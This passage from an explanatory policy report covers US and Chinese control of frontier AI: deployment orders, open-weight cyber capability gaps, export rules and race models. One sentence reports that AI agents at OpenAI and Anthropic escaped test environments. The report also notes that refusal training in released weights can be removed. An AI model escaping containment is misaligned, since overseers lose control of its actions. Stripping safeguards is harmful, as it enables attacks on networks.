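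Officials may also hide bad news from their superiors. Graylin reports that China judges its regional leaders on four things: jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Provincial officials review filings first. If a provincial reviewer discovered that a local company's best model could attack power stations, reporting it would threaten the first three of those goals, while the danger would fall mostly on people elsewhere. Nobody has shown that a reviewer has suppressed such a finding, and the present tests are unlikely to produce one.

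China's history of disease control shows why the concern is reasonable. After officials in Beijing concealed the extent of the SARS epidemic in 2003, the government built a computer network that let hospitals report new infections directly to the national authorities. The network worked, but when the first cases of Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals there reportedly deferred to local officials instead of using it, because doctors and officials still had reasons not to alarm anyone.

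A president who has promised to beat China has little reason to welcome a test result that would hold back the leading American model. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that at their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", and China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposed slowdown as "fearmongering". Still, neither government has ruled out acting against a particular model, and the June order shows that the Trump administration will stop an American company's product when it sees a specific threat.

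### Safety powers and disfavoured companies

A government that can stop a model for safety reasons can also use that power to punish its maker. In China, the two uses are hard to separate because the filing tests cover criticism of the state as a harm. In the United States, a dispute between the government and Anthropic raised the issue in 2026.

In March the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), which reports on the June order. Such a label can shut a company out of military contracts and stop other contractors from using its products in their military work. The department and Anthropic had disagreed over Anthropic's ban on the military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human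 involvement. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

The department had a serious argument. Elected governments answer for how their armed forces act, and a supplier with a veto might use it during an operation. No army lets a rifle's maker decide when soldiers may fire it, and the law already governs surveillance and weapons.

Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities. It considered the label retaliation because the government had designed such measures for suppliers that a foreign enemy might sabotage. The department had also threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply the models on its terms, which is hard to reconcile with calling them a risk. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action,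 finding that it looked like punishment for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

The public evidence neither establishes nor rules out a political motive for the June order against Fable 5. The government published no evidence for the order, so it could look like a continuation of the dispute with Anthropic. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, OpenAI soon received a similar request, and the dispute had shown signs of easing in parts of the government by early June. Doubt about the motive is itself harmful, because companies that suspect officials will use a safety finding against them have a reason to share fewer findings.

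Published criteria and an independent appeal would reduce the doubt. A company could then show that its model met the same standard as a competitor's, and a court could check whether the government had applied the standard evenly. China publishes detailed criteria but has no independent court likely to overrule the CAC on a political matter. The United States has independent courts but had no published criteria in June.

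### Safety in China's other industries

Aviation is the most encouraging evidence from China that a centralised state can become good at safety. In the spring of 2002, two Chinese airliners crashed about three weeks apart, killing 241 people. The regulator tightened its supervision, drawing heavily on American rules and training. From August 2010 until March 2022, no Chinese airline had a fatal crash. Central authority helped, because the regulator could impose the same rules on every airline and ground those that broke them.

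Regulating safety was easier for China in aviation than it would be in AI. Everyone notices a plane crash, and foreign regulators can refuse to let an unsafe airline land. The rules China adopted had also been tested for decades elsewhere. An attacker's use of a chatbot may never be discovered, and nobody yet has AI rules refined by decades of accidents.

Chinese regulators have been better at preventing failures than at explaining them. In March 2022 a China Eastern flight crashed with 132 people on board, and three years later the regulator had still not published a final report. After a high-speed train collision near Wenzhou killed 40 people in July 2011, workers buried part of the wreckage within about a day. Strong public outcry eventually led the government to publish an inquiry, which blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor management. Other countries learn little from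 accidents that a state keeps to itself, and its own engineers may learn less too. This could matter more for AI than for aviation, because much of what people know about dangerous behaviour in models comes from published incidents.

### Companies overlook danger too

Companies also have reasons to overlook dangers. Launching first wins customers, while much of the damage from a dangerous model falls on other people. In aviation, for example, American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and in 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the flight-control software involved in two crashes that killed 346 people.

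AI companies write most of their own safety rules. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, has outside experts grade the main developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were evaluating their models for severe risks, but that they covered a narrow range of risks, their tests had weak validity, and the external reviews were "far from independent". By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five American developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, though these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who decides. The index rated Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but urged the company to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. A company can weaken such a promise whenever competition makes it hard to keep, and no outside body can hold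 the company to the original wording.

Government inspection is most useful when officials don't share the company's reasons for ignoring dangers. American officials had no stake in Fable 5's sales, so they were free to decide how seriously to take Amazon's warning. Chinese officials are less independent of AI companies. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups. A state that certifies a company's models while owning part of the company and relying on it for growth would lose money and prestige if it found the models dangerous.

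## What national control cannot reach

Even an inspector with the right tests and no stake in the result can stop only the uses within its reach. The US government cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 with a single letter because Anthropic kept the model's weights on computers it controlled. The government could not do the same with an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers.

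### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, add a filter when someone finds a new jailbreak, or switch the model off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. A downloaded copy will still refuse harmful requests if the developer trained it to, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

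Governments still have some power over open-weight models because the largest are hard to run. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most people therefore probably use a copy hosted by a cloud company, and a government can give orders to cloud companies on its territory. It can do little about a host abroad or a well-funded group with its own machines.

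When a government blocks a domestic product, users may switch to a foreign one because they still have the same work to do. A Canadian firm that loses access to an American coding model may be able to connect its software to a Chinese one the same day. Malicious users probably have more reason to switch than honest ones, since a hosted model's filters obstruct them and they can remove the safeguards from a downloaded one.

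### Coverage as a product

Coverage, the share of harmful use that a national measure actually reaches, is the product of two shares:

coverage = h × r

Here h is the share of harmful use that goes through hosted services, and r is the share of that hosted use within the government's reach. If h is 80 per cent and r is 75 per cent, coverage is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent of harmful use is split evenly between downloaded copies and hosted services that the government can't reach.

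Coverage depends on who the harmful users are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that amateurs carry out 90 per cent of attacks but cause only 30 per cent of the damage, and that foreign intelligence services account for the rest. Amateurs rely on ordinary hosted services, so the government reaches 76 per cent of their use. It reaches only 15 per cent of the intelligence services' use. Coverage is then about 70 per cent of attacks but only 33 per cent of damage. The official reason for the June order was fear of foreign military intelligence, where coverage is probably lowest.

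Some of the people a measure reaches will find a substitute. If a share m of them switch to a model that is q times as useful for doing harm, the measure reduces harm by h × r × (1 − m × q). If coverage is 60 per cent, half of the users switch and the substitute is 80 per cent as useful, harm falls by 0.60 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 36 per cent. Both m and q rise as open-weight models improve, so the value of a national measure depends on how quickly those models catch up.

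### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI used two kinds of test to measure the gap, which it defines as the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model that matches its results.

The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually need more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

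In the second test, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without help. One such network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers. Attacking it requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Open-weight model | Result on separate tasks | Gap | Result on "The Last Ones" | Gap |
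|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (China's Z.ai) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's main estimate is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months. DeepSeek trailed by more than that on the simulated network, because Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and was not the best closed model for cyberattacks even when it was released. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

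AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly more capable than the results suggest.

A more serious limitation is that the closed models in the comparison date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. If no open-weight model matches Mythos Preview until January 2027, the gap for that model will be nine months.

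With Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the gap seems to depend on the skill. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), from a German site about AI, lists the company's own results. On CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, against 83.8 for Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both by a wider margin at turning flaws into working attacks. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, so Fable 5's lead in finding flaws lasted at most 80 days. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* points out that Z.ai had trained the model on this kind of task, so the score may overstate its ability.

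A model can also be close to the frontier overall but much further behind in cyber ability. AKE's *China* (2026), a briefing from a risk consultancy, reports that independent evaluators ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. But Webster cites a US and British government analysis that rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind the frontier.

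### Did users switch to GLM-5.2?

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable. *China* (2026), by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, called it almost as proficient as Mythos at finding software flaws, but AISI's results put it level with Opus 4.6, a much weaker model than Mythos. The two assessments may concern different skills. GLM-5.2 scored 77.2 on CyberGym, not far below Fable 5, but only 24.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from real flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, still behind the American models.

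So foreigners who lost Fable 5 had a cheap, partial substitute within weeks. AISI calculated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

There is little evidence, though, that the order made people switch. The best-documented case is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack on its systems, but the order had ended by then, and Hugging Face switched because of the American companies' own filters. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, but that was before the order. Most of Anthropic's customers still had a closer substitute in Opus 4.8.

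Download counts would not settle whether Fable 5 users moved to GLM-5.2, because an automated system may download the same file many times and one copy may serve a thousand people. A service that sells access to many companies' models could provide better evidence by checking whether customers who had used Fable 5 moved to GLM-5.2 more often than its other customers did, and whether they returned to Fable 5 after 1 July.

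Harmful users leave even fewer records, but some already use open tools. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### China's difficulty with its own models

China has the same problem with models that its own companies publish. If a Brazilian firm downloads a Chinese model and builds a product for Brazilians, it doesn't have to file anything with the CAC, which has no say in what the product does.

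The spread of these models also gives China influence. Cheung and Wang note that Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and that developers have published more than 100,000 variants of Qwen on Hugging Face. They quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules".

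But Chinese officials can't take back a published model either, and a foreign attacker could use it against Chinese networks. Some Chinese scholars therefore want tiers of control. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a simple filing for basic open-source technology, security assessments and export controls for frontier technology, and in principle no open release for technology that bears on national security. Huang Li would forbid companies to publish weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. Webster thinks the leadership has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

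Chinese companies have begun to release models in stages. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. For those 11 days, it could restrict cyber use by blocking requests or closing accounts. Any limits it still places on its own service don't bind people who run the model elsewhere.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners had access in the meantime. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay.

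Z.ai described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only while Z.ai hosts the model. The refusal training stays in the released weights, but users can remove it. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model after release.

The licence provides one more check. According to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), organisations with yearly revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review to sell access to GLM-5.3. This covers the biggest cloud companies, which would probably host much of the ordinary use. Criminals can ignore the licence, but they still need a powerful computer. KIberblick gives the minimum as 217 gigabytes, which rules out most laptops but not a rented server.

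Two weeks help only the defenders who use them. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

### The October export catalogue

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The table shows the main proposals for AI models and agents, as described in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

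| Subject | Prohibited exports | Restricted exports |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Large models trained on China's "core data" | Models of any size trained on "important data" |
| AI agents | Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above a set level of performance |
| Cyber tools | Generation of malicious code | Discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Largest models | – | More than 10^26 computing operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability |

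Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the limit. But AsiaOne reports that the draft excludes technology already in the public domain, so it would not cover K3. It also would not cover GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for seven weeks when the ministries proposed to restrict exports of AI that finds vulnerabilities.

The draft turns on a distinction between offering a service abroad and transferring the model. A bank in Brazil, for example, could use a Chinese model in four ways:

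- It sends requests to the Chinese company's API. The draft doesn't apply, even if the model is on the restricted list.
- The Chinese company runs the model in its own data centre in Brazil. The company needs an export licence but can use a simplified procedure.
- The bank obtains unpublished weights and runs them on its own servers. This is a transfer of technology, so a restricted model needs a licence and a prohibited one can't leave China.
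- The bank downloads weights that the company has already published. The bank needs no permission. For new open releases, the draft offers automatic licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

In the first two cases, the company can still cut the bank off, and Beijing could order it to. In the last case, the company can't, yet the rules are nearly as light. This makes sense if the government wants open models to spread and doesn't yet consider most of them dangerous.

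The American order of June took the opposite approach by treating foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. The United States has so far not controlled published weights. Even the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict them, and Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for doing so. An essay in Lawfare adds that American sanctions and export controls restrict what goes into Chinese laboratories but cannot restrict what they release. Some people in Washington have proposed banning open-weight models by country of origin. A ban would bind American companies and cloud hosts, but it would not stop a foreign attacker from using the models.

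On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration and could release models openly and license them abroad (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*, 2026). The approval let both companies continue publishing and licensing under the new procedure. It was not their first permission to operate internationally, since foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models. Two approvals within six days suggest that the registration requirements are light, at least for favoured companies, but they are poor evidence of how officials would treat a new model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

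### Time for repairs, or customers for rivals

People draw opposite lessons from the limits of national control. Some conclude that a lead of a few months is still worth having. AISI calls this lead "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

If defenders repaired half of the remaining serious flaws every 60 days, about 9 per cent would remain after seven months, 25 per cent after four months, and 40 per cent after the 80 days that separated Fable 5 from GLM-5.3's weights. The rate is invented, and real software gains new flaws all the time, but the calculation shows how many more flaws a shorter lead could leave unrepaired.

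If this reading is right, attacks that depend on a new ability should stay rare until an open-weight model has it, and once one does, organisations that had early access should suffer less than others. AISI has measured how long open-weight models take to catch up, but there is little public evidence on how much defenders fix in that time.

State control may instead let rivals take the market and set the standards. The think tank ORF Middle East argues in *The Hugging Face Hack* that restrictions have "relocated the frontier rather than curtailing attacks", and that open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in most countries for now. The approved lists for the strongest American models cover a few hundred organisations, and nobody can know who will be attacked next. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, explains that Chinese companies hope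 to profit by using open models to win users, who then buy cloud and support services.

If this reading is right, American companies would lose foreign customers after each restriction. Customers who lost access would be more likely to leave than others, and many would stay away after the restriction ended. Developers would also build more of their products on Chinese models, which would give Chinese technical standards more weight. The growth of Qwen fits this prediction, but it began well before June 2026. Low prices and downloadable weights would have attracted users without any American order, and American companies mostly choose to keep their best models closed. The June order may have helped Chinese developers a little. Repeated orders could help them more, because firms would start to plan around the next one.

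Both readings can be true, since a government may gain a few months of protection but lose customers for years. A lead is useful only if defenders can use the better model while it lasts. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost two weeks to the June order. If the lead was four to seven months, they lost about 7 to 12 per cent of it.

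## How one country's controls change its rivals' choices

When a government gives up part of a technical lead, its rivals may take more care because they feel less pressure, or less care because they now have a better chance of winning. Race models, in which competitors trade safety for speed, help predict which response is more likely.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind for AI, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

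A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. But its victories now end in disaster slightly more often, and with n teams it wins one race in n, so the cut costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

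s = μ / (e × n)

Adding teams or increasing enmity makes every team less careful. A larger μ makes them more careful, because capability counts for more than cutting corners.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore won't try to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20 per cent risk of disaster and a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 per cent risk.

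The table applies the model's formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The risk rises when teams know how they compare with their rivals, because a team that learns it is weak gambles, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The percentages are useless as forecasts, since the model assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit and that a team without precautions always causes a disaster.

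A government can limit this race at home by setting a minimum safety level for every company in the country, so that none can gain an advantage over the others by going lower. It can also bind foreign companies that sell in its market, as the AI Act does. But it can't set a minimum for the work another state's laboratories do for their own government, so the race between states continues.

### What rivals know about each other

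In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. Two states compete, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety, and state i beats state j with probability

e^(m × k_i) / (e^(m × k_i) + e^(m × k_j))

In this formula, e is a constant equal to about 2.718 and m is "decisiveness". A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and about 88 per cent if m is 10.

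More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small reduction in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and abandon caution. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above.

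Their historical cases fit both halves of the result. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had 4, so accurate information might have prevented some of the rush. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed American leaders that the Soviets were level or ahead in space, and they sped up.

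The atomic bomb is their main example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942 the American and British governments thought success was predictable, and the United States spent heavily and accepted more risk. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity rose along with decisiveness, and the case doesn't isolate the effect of either.

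Ding and people who think being at the frontier decides the competition disagree roughly about the size of m for AI. It is low if Ding is right that a few months' lead decides little, and high if the frontier is decisive. When m is low, the models predict that states have room to be careful.

When rivals know each other's capabilities, the effect of a slowdown also depends on who slows down. Test scores and published weights show roughly where American and Chinese models stand. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead at maximum enmity, and its government imposes a delay that reduces its capability by 0.2 without making its system safer. In the 2013 model, the lead shrinks to 0.1, and the leader's safety level falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as it tries to stay in front. If the laggard slows down instead, the lead widens and the leader's safety level rises. A leading state's controls therefore need to make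 its systems safer, for instance through better testing, because delay alone could make the race more dangerous.

### Two equal countries

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows when a country benefits from adopting controls. Countries A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and whichever wins has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident. An accident is worth 0 to both. A values its own safe victory at 1 and B's safe victory at v, which is 1 minus A's enmity.

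Now A adds controls. Its chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, and its accident risk if it wins falls to 4 per cent. The total risk of an accident falls from 10 to 7.6 per cent (0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.10). The rest of the world gains, and so does B, which wins more often and faces a safer competitor. For A the outcome is worth:

- without controls, 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.90 × v = 0.45 + 0.45v
- with controls, 0.4 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.90 × v = 0.384 + 0.54v

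A is better off with controls only when 0.09v is more than 0.066, which means v must be above about 0.73.

The controls lower A's chance of a safe victory by 6.6 percentage points and raise B's by 9. A should accept that exchange only if v, the value it places on B's victories relative to its own, is at least 0.73. The choice depends on how hostile the two countries are, because everyone shares the fall in accident risk while A alone bears the loss of victories. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have run fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. If B is an ally, v might well be 0.9, and A should adopt the controls. If B is an enemy, v might be 0.2, and A should refuse them even though they would make the world safer.

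The threshold depends heavily on how much speed the controls cost.

| A's chance of winning with controls | A gains if B's safe victory is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 47% | nothing (A always gains) |
| 45% | 40% of its own |
| 40% | 73% of its own |
| 35% | 84% of its own |

A control that lowers country A's chance of winning by three percentage points or less is worth adopting even against a bitter enemy, because it makes A's own victories safer by enough to outweigh the lost speed.

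The example also assumes that B's behaviour stays the same. If B cut corners in response and its accident risk rose above 14 per cent, total risk would be higher than before A acted. The 2013 model suggests the opposite response, because a country that is further ahead has more room to be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of rival states, finds that a lagging state holds back from a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

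The temptation may be stronger for A, which has fallen behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money immediately, but it added to a risk for the player who made it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Unsafe choices depended not only on players' taste for risk but also on their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. The players were volunteers playing for money, not governments, and their unsafe choices put only themselves at risk, whereas an AI disaster could hit both sides. Still, if officials feel the same fear, a country that adopted controls calmly may drop them as soon as its rival pulls ahead.

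### If both countries held back

Now suppose B can adopt the same controls. If both countries do, each again wins half the time, and the accident risk is 4 per cent. The table shows what each outcome is worth when each country values the other's safe victory half as much as its own.

| | B without controls | B with controls |
|---|---|---|
| A without controls | A 0.675, B 0.675 | A 0.732, B 0.654 |
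| A with controls | A 0.654, B 0.732 | A 0.720, B 0.720 |

The usual argument for racing is that two rival countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather have controls on both sides than on neither, but each does better without its own controls, whatever the other chooses, so both race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that picture. It argues that advocates overestimate the gains from racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The example gives this objection some support when hostility is moderate. When v is between about 0.63 and 0.73, a country should keep its controls if the other does and drop them if the other doesn't. Neither country has a reason to cheat as long as it is confident that the other will keep its controls.

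More hostile countries can still both keep their controls if cheating is likely to be noticed, so inspection can partly replace goodwill. Suppose that A secretly drops its controls and B may find out in time to drop its own. At v = 0.5, A loses more than it gains by cheating if the chance of discovery is above about 21 per cent. At v = 0, where each side regards the other's success as no better than a disaster, the chance has to be above 67 per cent.

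Another route is to compensate the weaker side. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when leading brings high rewards, it works only for some sizes of gap between the rivals.

### Whether deployment controls slow the race

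The example assumes that controls make A lose an additional tenth of all races. Controls on deployment may have a much smaller effect, because they can leave research and internal use alone. China's filing rules exempt both. While a company waits for permission to sell a model, it can use the model to write code or help build the next one, and a government can use it too. The company loses revenue, but the economic cost of a few months' delay is modest.

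The same gap limits the safety gain. The AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments before anyone had sold the models as finished products in that setting, so a filing rule or suspension order aimed at public services might not have applied to them. If deployment controls covered only half of the avoidable risk, A's accident risk might fall to 7 per cent instead of 4, while its chance of winning fell only to 49 per cent. Total risk would then fall to about 8.5 per cent rather than 7.6. A would still gain however hostile it was, mainly because modest deployment controls have a smaller effect.

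Safety may also speed adoption by making people trust AI. People in the United Arab Emirates, for example, trust and use AI far more than Americans do. If controls raised trust at home enough to bring A's chance of winning back to 47 per cent, hostility would stop mattering. But nobody has shown that controls raise trust that much, and wider use at home helps in a race for the most capable model only to the extent that it pays for training.

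The power to switch models off also gives a government something to offer a rival, because it can't credibly promise that its companies will hold back unless it can bind them. The June order showed that Washington could get a leading model withdrawn within hours, and anyone abroad could confirm it by trying to log in. Beijing has similar power over hosted services, though neither government has it over published weights. But a rival can easily see only the products on sale. A state could keep its promise to hold its best model off the market while using that model in secret or training its successor. Mutual restraint in deployment is therefore easy to check and requires each side to give up fairly little. Restraint in training would matter more, but checking it would require inspectors or some other way of seeing inside data centres.

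### Calls to slow down and Beijing's answer

In September 2026, several heads of American AI companies called for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the longest argument in an essay on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sums up the essay's three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and having the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

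The third step follows the logic of the race models, since a longer lead leaves more room for caution. It also shows the other side that its success is considered dangerous. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In the terms of the example, this is a very low v, and it comes from the person asking for restraint. It explains why he wants American companies to slow down together and China to be unable to take advantage of the slowdown.

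Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development. President Trump also dismissed the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", which describes a highly decisive race.

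Lee offers another reason for Beijing's answer. She writes that Americans debate safety versus speed, while Chinese officials mostly debate control versus speed. In an essay that month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with threats to political security, such as hostile forces spreading fake videos of leaders. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. Slowing frontier AI development would do little about fake videos, because weaker models can already make them.

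### A dialogue without a slowdown

Before meeting Xi in Washington in late September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. The summit produced a dialogue and incident channel, and the two governments' statements on it match closely except for the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

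Neither text said which incidents would justify a warning. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without a threshold, an official who discovers an escaped model has to decide alone whether telling a rival would embarrass the country, a decision that is easy to get wrong.

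Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods looks attractive in the two-country example because it can make B safer without slowing A. If A's help cuts B's accident risk from 10 to 8 per cent and changes nothing else, A gains whenever v is above zero.

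But the help may also make B faster. At v = 0.5, A loses overall if B's chance of winning rises by more than about 1 percentage point. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded before the leaders' meeting in May, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, said that learning how to test for a dangerous ability can help a laboratory build it. He still thought the two sides could safely share fairly general information, and that this was worth doing because Chinese laboratories' testing for frontier risks was far below the American level. He had very low expectations of a hotline or a grand bargain.

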